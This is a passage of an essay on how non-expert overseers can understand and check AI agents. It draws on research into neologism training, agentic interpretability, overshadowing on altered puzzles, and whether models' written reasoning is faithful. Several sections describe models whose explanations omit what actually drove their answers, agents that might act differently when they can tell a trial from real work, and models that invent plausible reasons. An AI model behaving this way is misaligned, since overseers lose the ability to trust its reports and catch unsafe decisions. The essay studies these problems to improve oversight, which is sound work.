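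Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may always be able to describe a new idea with a longer combination of existing words, but say that long descriptions get in the way of communication and are hard to combine. It would be difficult to form "houseboat" from "house", for example, if we had to define a house each time. They also dispute the objection that machines will come to think more like people as they improve, because a machine that can do things people can't is likely to have more concepts that people lack. The chess study gives this some support.

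The reply about long descriptions is right about convenience, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also say that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it, and understanding is the harder problem for an overseer. A short name saves time for people who know what it stands for, but it also helps others carry on a conversation without knowing, as the project manager might with "vibration-cleared".

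### Training a model to respond to a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open language model from Google. A language model first turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word with its own embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged.

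To give the word a meaning, they took 700 questions and added to each a request for the kind of answer the new word was meant to name. They paired each request with an answer that had the intended property, such as flattery, and with one of the model's normal answers. Training adjusted only the numbers that represent the new word in the model, to make the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely. They gave the model no definition, so the word's meaning had to come from these examples.

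They tried seven properties, which included long answers, single-sentence answers, flattery, refusals and wrong answers. They measured how far the new word moved the model's behaviour from normal towards the training examples:

(score with the new word − normal score) ÷ (score of the training examples − normal score)

For flattery, another model rated normal answers at 1.6 out of 10 and the training examples at 8.5. Answers produced with the new word closed 103 percent of that gap, so they were slightly more flattering than the examples. The average over the seven properties was 92 percent, and the lowest result was 36 percent, for the word for long answers.

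New words can also be used together. Hewitt and colleagues trained three at once, for short answers, answers with more numbers in them, and answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability. Nobody has a ready description of the last property, so it comes closest to a machine concept. The model produced it 67 percent of the time when prompted with the new word and 28 percent of the time when given five examples instead. When the model was asked for all three properties together, it scored 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples, on a combined measure from 0 to 1. Even with the new words, it still failed quite often to produce at least one of the properties.

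### Checking what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model to describe its new words. It described the word trained on wrong answers as meaning answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning, although its training had included no such description. Because a model may make up such descriptions, they tested each one by substituting it for the word in the prompt. An accurate description should change the model's behaviour about as much as the word does.

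Long descriptions did fairly well on this test, closing 83 percent of the gap on average. But a more powerful model wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to a dozen questions, and it may sometimes have based them on how Gemma behaved in those answers rather than on what Gemma said about the word.

Single-word synonyms did much worse. The most common one for each property closed 25 percent of the gap on average. For the word that made the model use "like" more often, the synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect. Training for that word had started from the embedding of "single", so the model may have been giving synonyms for "single".

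The strangest synonym Gemma gave for the word that produced single-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from about 43 sentences to 16. Asked this way for a tiramisu recipe, it listed three ingredients and told the cook to repeat. The effect was stronger in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the new word. Its typical answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for brevity, though people don't use it that way. Both models come from Google, so they may have learned this from similar training.

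A company could use the same check on its agent's vocabulary. Suppose the agent explains "vibration-cleared" as "free of resonance at every speed the pump will run at". The company could give a fresh copy of the agent two hundred old frames, with that explanation in place of the term, and see whether it clears the same ones. If the copy rejects forty frames that the agent had called "vibration-cleared", the explanation is wrong, and the project manager can learn this without knowing any engineering. If the lists match, she can conclude only that the explanation and the term have the same effect on the agent. "Lack" would pass a test like this to some extent, even though a person would learn nothing about short answers from it.

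### Whether such words make a pidgin

The new words share some features with the contact languages Galison found among physicists and engineers. They serve a narrow purpose and work even though the two sides don't share an understanding of what is behind them. They can also combine with each other and with ordinary English, so they have a grammar, which boundary objects lack.

But both sides speak a pidgin. In this experiment, a person could write the new word and the model could respond to it, but Hewitt and colleagues did not allow the model to produce the word in its answers. The Rad Lab's engineers could complain if an equivalent circuit gave the wrong result, and the physicists could revise it. Here, the researchers fixed the word's meaning in advance with their examples, and the model could not use the word to identify a case the examples had missed.

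Most of the new words also stood for properties that people already understood, such as flattery. These words help people control a model but teach them little they didn't know. Hewitt and colleagues had no human learners. A model learned to use the new words and, with some help, to describe them. Programs counted words and sentences, and a model graded the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a person can learn to use a machine's concept from a new word, discuss it, or judge a claim that depends on it.

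### Models that teach their users

A language model might do this teaching itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should take the initiative in a conversation, work out what the user knows and where they are confused, and use this to help them understand how the model behaves. The paper calls this agentic interpretability and contrasts it with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internals without its help.

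Their example is a hypothetical talking chess tutor. It would notice that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slow manoeuvring, introduce a suitable superhuman concept under a new name, set puzzles on it and answer questions. The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves, and Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try alternatives against the program. Such interaction would be closer to how Collins learned physics, although the tutor would be the only practitioner the player learned from.

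Kim and colleagues also describe how to test whether the teaching worked. After the lesson, the learner predicts what the model will do with new cases. For example, the project manager might predict which of 50 frames the agent would approve. If she got 30 right before the lesson and 45 after, she would have learned something about the agent.

An overseer who learns to predict an agent's verdicts might still know nothing more about pumps. If the agent approves every welded frame that carries less than half its permitted load, she could learn that rule, predict all 50 verdicts correctly and then approve the frame that resonates. In chess, by contrast, learning to predict AlphaZero is nearly the same as learning to play well. An overseer has to judge whether the agent is right, so she needs to compare its verdicts with how the frames turned out as well as with her own predictions.

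### Learning from the party being overseen

An overseer who learns from the agent depends on the system she is supposed to check. Kim and colleagues largely concede this. Their approach relies on a cooperative model, and they say inspective methods may be better when safety is at stake and a model might be deceptive. Writing in 2025, they thought most advanced models did not consistently deceive people in serious ways, and that researchers should use this period to catch up.

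This can go wrong even if the agent isn't deceptive. If it has overlooked the pump's range of speeds, its lesson will leave out speed too, and the project manager will probably come away more confident but no more likely to ask about it. Kim and colleagues also warn that models often can't identify why they do well at some things and badly at others, so even an honest tutor may be unable to point out its own weak spots. A good teacher needs to know what the project manager doesn't understand, but that knowledge would also help anyone who wanted to get a weak proposal past her.

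One proposal is that researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery, and compare its answers with the effects of the alteration. Whether a model's words match its computation is a separate question, and this work needs specialists. But the project manager could borrow a simpler idea from the same proposal and test how the model responds to hypothetical cases.

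She could ask a colleague to change the lines of the test report one at a time and have the agent judge each version afresh. With some sixty lines, that would take a script and perhaps an afternoon. If a weaker grade of steel changed the verdict but a much wider range of speeds didn't, she could take that result to the vibration engineer, who would immediately understand it. She would be relying on the agent's behaviour rather than its explanation of itself. But the agent might behave differently if it could tell a trial from a real proposal, and the method can't reveal a hazard that the report never mentions.

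### Who is learning in the tests

A stricter standard for this kind of teaching exists outside games. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses the term "ultra-strong" for a machine learner that can teach people what it has found in a way that measurably improves their own performance. The paper proposes testing AI scientists by whether human scientists taught by the system can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. The test measures people's ability to use a concept rather than their reports of understanding it.

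Other recent work has moved towards using language models as readers instead of people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes tools for making statistical models easier to interpret and tests them this way. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how well these tests measure what people can interpret, and leaves user studies for later. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) call human learning "an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy" in the title of their paper.

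Testing on models is much cheaper, and Kim and colleagues recommend it as a quick substitute for testing on people while researchers develop their methods. But the results may not carry over to people. In the chess study, a machine pupil had learned all 13 concepts, yet the grandmasters' scores failed to rise on five of them. Some of that is surely noise, since there were only four puzzles per concept. But the example of "lack" also suggests that a lesson could succeed with a model and still baffle a person.

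The pump company could test its agent's unnamed pattern, and should probably start with a group of vibration engineers. Half would study old machines with the agent's explanation of the pattern, and half would study the same machines without it. Both halves would then predict which frames in a new set had cracked. If the first half did better, the pattern would be real and people could learn to use it. Next, the engineers could review some of the agent's claims about particular frames, a few of them deliberately false, and say which they would accept.

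The project manager would learn about the pattern last, in the ordinary way, from engineers who had used it for a while, disagreed about it and found where it failed. That might take years, and by then the developer may well have replaced the agent with one that sorts frames differently. In the meantime, the company would do better to treat the agent's claim about the pattern as a reason to test the frame, because nobody there could say whether the claim justified approving it.

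## Tests of whether language models share the experts' conversation

If the project manager can't spend years with vibration engineers, she might use a language model as an interpreter. She could give it the engineers' reports and meeting minutes and have it list, in an accountant's terms, the parts of the agent's proposal that would worry the engineers. If agents take over the testing and few engineers remain, she may have only a model's talk about pump frames to learn from. In both cases she needs to know whether the model has learned what engineers say to each other, or only what they have published.

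### What the written record leaves out

Collins argued in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) that intelligence has a social basis, and that we should not congratulate ourselves on building it until nobody can tell a computer's social understanding from a person's. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that language models come closer to human socialisation than earlier machines did, because they learn from a society's language instead of from rules that programmers write.

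Collins thinks language models start in the wrong place, though. Children learn to speak in a family, learn to read and write at school, and may eventually join a specialist group, where they again learn a great deal by talking. A language model starts most of the way through the school stage, with text, and takes in everyone's at once. Families and research groups restrict what a newcomer hears, which Collins thinks is partly why they teach so well. Developers later correct the model using people's ratings of its answers, which he compares to giving it an upbringing after the fact.

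*Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes Collins as an outsider to AI, and Collins agrees. He says he would have no hope of passing an imitation game on the AI content of his own 2024 paper. In his defence, he says that AI researchers are trying to reproduce human intelligence and that he is an expert on human knowledge.

Collins and Thorne apply the argument to research, using the early TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser, as an example. Many scientists built one from a circuit diagram and put its capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. A long lead resists the sudden rush of current that the laser needs. Builders could follow the habit without knowing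 this reason, which became widely understood only later. A model trained on the early diagrams would presumably have put the capacitor on the bench too.

Collins and Thorne think that physicists similarly learn to ignore fringe papers largely through conversations that models don't have access to. They accept that a model might reach similar judgements from patterns in the written record. But they did not give any model the fringe paper from Collins's survey, so this part of their argument is untested.

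Language models may eventually gain access to speech. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model that listens to physicists' conversations and learns what Collins learned from them, though like him it would lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They also think it would need to meet people in some sensible order, as a human newcomer does, and they worry that nobody could control what a model learned from an unlimited supply of speech.

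A small experiment suggests that records of people working together could be useful. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) describes language models trained on simulated agents that interacted during spatial planning tasks. These models coped better with situations that an expert acting alone would rarely get into. The agents were planning programs, and their interactions were very different from engineers' arguments, but those arguments also contain mistakes and corrections that the final report leaves out. The pump company could record its design meetings as training data, although engineers may say less if they know the recordings will be used this way.

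### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested models on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers to let her switch to the remaining one. She should switch, because her first choice has the car only one time in three.

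In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning.

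They therefore wrote a version that nobody had discussed, in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, and all 20 recommended switching. None of the models' answers mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat, to a car with no petrol, whereas all ten of the human answers that Collins and Thorne used did. Someone who wants a goat should stay with box A, which contains a goat two times in three.

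The contrast is striking, but less clean than ten against none. Collins and Thorne left out four of the fourteen people who replied, two because they gave no reason for their answer and two because they got stuck on the original puzzle. Collins and Thorne had also explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people first, which may have prompted them to look for what was different. Six of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini, so their failures were not independent. Since the question never says what the contestant wants, a model could also reasonably assume that she wants the car, as in the usual game. The people weren't especially good at the probabilities either, and two of the ten thought the remaining boxes were equally likely to hold a goat.

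The people were good at noticing that a detail had changed the point of the question. Some models mentioned the apocalypse only to say that it made no difference. An agent could do much the same with the pump frame, stating that the new pump will run at many speeds and then treating the month-long test as if that didn't matter.

Collins and Thorne expected models to solve their puzzle within a year or two, or sooner if developers intervened, because publishing it would put the answer in writing. We therefore learn very little when a model passes it now. Only a new puzzle can test their theory, and the result of one that Collins tried doesn't fit the theory well. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which would reveal where they were. ChatGPT answered perfectly. Probably no one had written about this version before, and Collins and Thorne admit they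 don't know how ChatGPT did it.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the apocalypse question, but *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) poses a similar one. In its version, two of the three doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants the one whose billionaire owner will pay a great deal to get it back. The host, who can't tell the two sheep apart, opens a door and reveals the ordinary one.

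This time she should stay. If she had first picked the ordinary sheep, the host would have had to show her the billionaire's. He would have shown her the ordinary sheep half the time if she had picked the car, and always if she had picked the billionaire's sheep. She is therefore twice as likely to have picked the billionaire's sheep as the car, so staying wins two times in three. Several models still answered "switch". Ambiguity doesn't excuse the error, since the puzzle states exactly what the contestant wants.

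Avena and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96 percent on 50 textbook probability exercises and 59 percent on 20 that were meant to mislead intuition. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped with the misleading exercises, on which the best score was 84 percent.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people on riddles. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. The researchers altered 30 riddles to remove the trick, in this case by changing the second "Friday" to "Monday". Nine models got 85 percent of the genuine riddles right but only 51 percent of the altered ones. A hundred people got 51 percent of the genuine riddles right and 81 percent of the altered ones.

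To check whether the models had memorised the riddles, the researchers also gave them the first 40 percent of each one and asked them to continue it. When a model could recite a riddle almost word for word, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes a similar weakness in eleven models, which were nearly perfect on 25 well-known logic puzzles but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions.

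Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, a term they take from machine learning. It occurs when so much writing supports one answer that a model gives that answer even when the question has changed. In one of their examples, GPT-4o answered 50 percent when told that a dead cat had spent a day in a box with a radioactive isotope and asked how likely the cat was to be alive.

A proposal for a steel frame probably resembles many others in which a frame at half its permitted load was safe. It differs from them in the range of speeds, which an interpreter that had read all those proposals might be especially likely to overlook.

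These results support Collins and Thorne on overshadowing, but they don't show that every model must fail this way. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91 percent over both kinds of riddle and answered most of the altered ones literally, while every other model treated more than a third of them as trick questions. The developers presumably trained these models on much of the same public writing, so something other than that writing must have contributed to the difference.

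### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026 Collins and Thorne, with Robert Evans and Paul Newbury, published a classification of 13 ways language models fail. They trace all 13 to where models get their information. Three are failures to reflect on what the model knows, four arise in its dealings with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) highlights the "response imperative", a tendency to answer even when there is no reliable basis for doing so. Children, by contrast, learn when to admit that they aren't sure, as part of what the researchers call a classroom sensibility.

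The researchers illustrate each kind with an example, which shows that it can happen but not how often, or whether newer models still do it. Collins had already run into this problem in 2024. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books, of which one apparently didn't exist and two had altered versions of other people's titles. A referee told him that a later version no longer made these mistakes. Collins replied that the developer might have added a check on book titles without changing the underlying tendency.

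The response imperative is especially dangerous in an interpreter. Suppose the minutes record that the engineers rejected a similar frame but do not give the reason. A colleague who had read them would tell the project manager that the reason was missing, but a model might supply a plausible one, such as the cost of the steel, and she would not know that none of the engineers had said it.

### Where the improvements come from

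Collins and Thorne's boldest claim is that language models seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are. In their conclusion, they accept that better designs, larger models and better training also help, and claim only that some apparent improvements depend on people having written the solutions down. This weaker claim is hard to dispute, and the glass doors may well be an example. The bolder claim is hard to reconcile with models solving problems that nobody had solved before.

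AlphaZero did not learn chess from human writing, but it isn't a language model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is closer to a direct test. It uses language models to propose computer programs, scores the programs automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method would need. The models had learned to write programs from people, but AlphaEvolve used the automatic scores to judge their new ideas.

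By June 2026, Avena and colleagues could treat contributions to research-level mathematics as a recognised strength of language models, even though the same paper shows the models failing on questions about sheep and doors. These contributions don't all deserve the same trust. Anyone patient enough can confirm AlphaEvolve's method by multiplying it out. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, leaving people to check only that the theorem is the one they meant. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose is still a claim until other mathematicians have gone through it, especially when the company that built the model announces the result.

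Collins and Thorne's reply to successes of this kind is that some fields are "hypernormal", meaning that their researchers agree so completely on assumptions and methods that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, where they see no reason why machines should not make valuable contributions. Checking a proof also follows settled rules, so they could say the same about much of mathematics.

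This distinction is reasonable, but it could become unfalsifiable if people call a field hypernormal only after a model has succeeded in it. Naming the fields in advance would be a better test. A pump frame seems to involve both kinds of work. The stress calculation follows settled rules, and an agent may soon do it better than any engineer. Engineers still argue about how much a month of quiet running proves, and no program can score their judgements until the machine has run for years.

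### Whether the explanation gives the real reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text reads much like an engineer thinking aloud. Researchers call it faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Explanations that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. The project manager therefore can't take a long explanation as a sign that it gives the model's real reasons.

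These are older models and the hints were artificial, so the percentages may not hold for newer models or for real engineering work.

A wrong explanation can also mislead another model. Avena and colleagues added a mistaken opinion to each of their misleading probability questions. A wrong answer alone reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 11 percent, and a wrong answer with reasons the researchers had made up reduced it by 7 percent. When the reasons came from another model that had made the mistake itself, accuracy fell by 34 percent. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. An interpreter that first reads the agent's case for the steel frame may therefore adopt any mistake in it. It would be safer to give the interpreter the test data first, have it write down its concerns, and then show it the agent's argument.

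Unfaithful explanations also undermine the idea that the project manager could learn by listening to the agent. Collins and Evans think talk can teach a practice only while practitioners keep their language consistent with what they do. When a vibration engineer says the speeds worry her, she measures the frame at those speeds, and her colleagues would notice if she never did. Someone who listens long enough learns which worries lead to a measurement and which are only complaints.

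Suppose instead that the agent writes that it considered resonance, when it approved the frame because it looked like earlier frames that people had approved. The project manager could become fluent in such explanations after listening to them for two years. Much of what she learned about pumps might be true, because the agent's language comes from engineers who once did the work. But she would have learned nothing about how the agent makes decisions, so she couldn't tell when to expect a bad one.

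People also give poor accounts of their own reasons. An engineer who says he went by the calculation may have gone by a hunch. But unlike an agent, he works beside people who see what he does and can contradict him. A company could give an agent some of the same scrutiny by regularly comparing its explanations with the log of what it opened and ran, and showing the project manager any mismatches.

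### When the agent learns the overseer's language

The agent could also explain engineering problems in the project manager's terms, instead of leaving her to learn the engineers'. This is probably easier, because people have written a great deal about budgets, contracts and audits. The agent could tell her that approving the frame based on a month at one speed is like judging a seasonal business by its accounts for June. An accountant would understand the problem at once without knowing what a natural frequency is.

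The comparison helps only because the agent has already noticed the problem. If it had overlooked the speeds, it could just as easily have compared the test to a clean audit, and she would have understood that wrong comparison equally well. She can judge whether a comparison makes sense in accounting, but checking whether it fits the frame requires knowledge of pumps.

She also can't rely on the conversation to reveal a misunderstanding. Conversation analysts use "repair" to mean the way people deal with trouble in talk, for example by asking what someone meant. Pütz argues that chatbots manage repair by using the human's feedback, without understanding what has gone wrong. If that is right, the agent will rephrase its case for as long as she says she is confused and stop when she seems satisfied, so a misunderstanding she hasn't noticed would go unrepaired.

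The agent still has good reason to learn her language, because she and the maintenance crew know things it doesn't, much as the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew things the scientists didn't. An agent that understood what the crew meant by a remark about the hoist could redesign the frame before anyone had to object. The company could check this easily, because the crew can see from the new drawing whether the hoist fits.

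Collins also worries that models write so fluently that they may in turn socialise us without our noticing, until we share their values or those of the people who control them. Something milder could happen at the pump company. After a year of reading proposals in excellent accountant's English, the project manager might come to think of a frame as a matter of cost, schedule and one percentage for the load, because the agent always presents it in those terms. She would find the proposals easier to read every month, and she might stop asking the engineers questions.

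The company could test an interpreter before relying on it. Sathyaprakash's questions from 2015 would no longer work because the answers are in print, but vibration engineers could write new ones about matters they have discussed recently but not yet published. The model would answer some after reading only the engineers' reports and others after also reading transcripts of their meetings. Engineers would then mark these answers alongside some from their own colleagues, without knowing the source of each. If the transcripts made no difference to the marks, the model would not be getting from the engineers' talk what Collins got from the physicists'.
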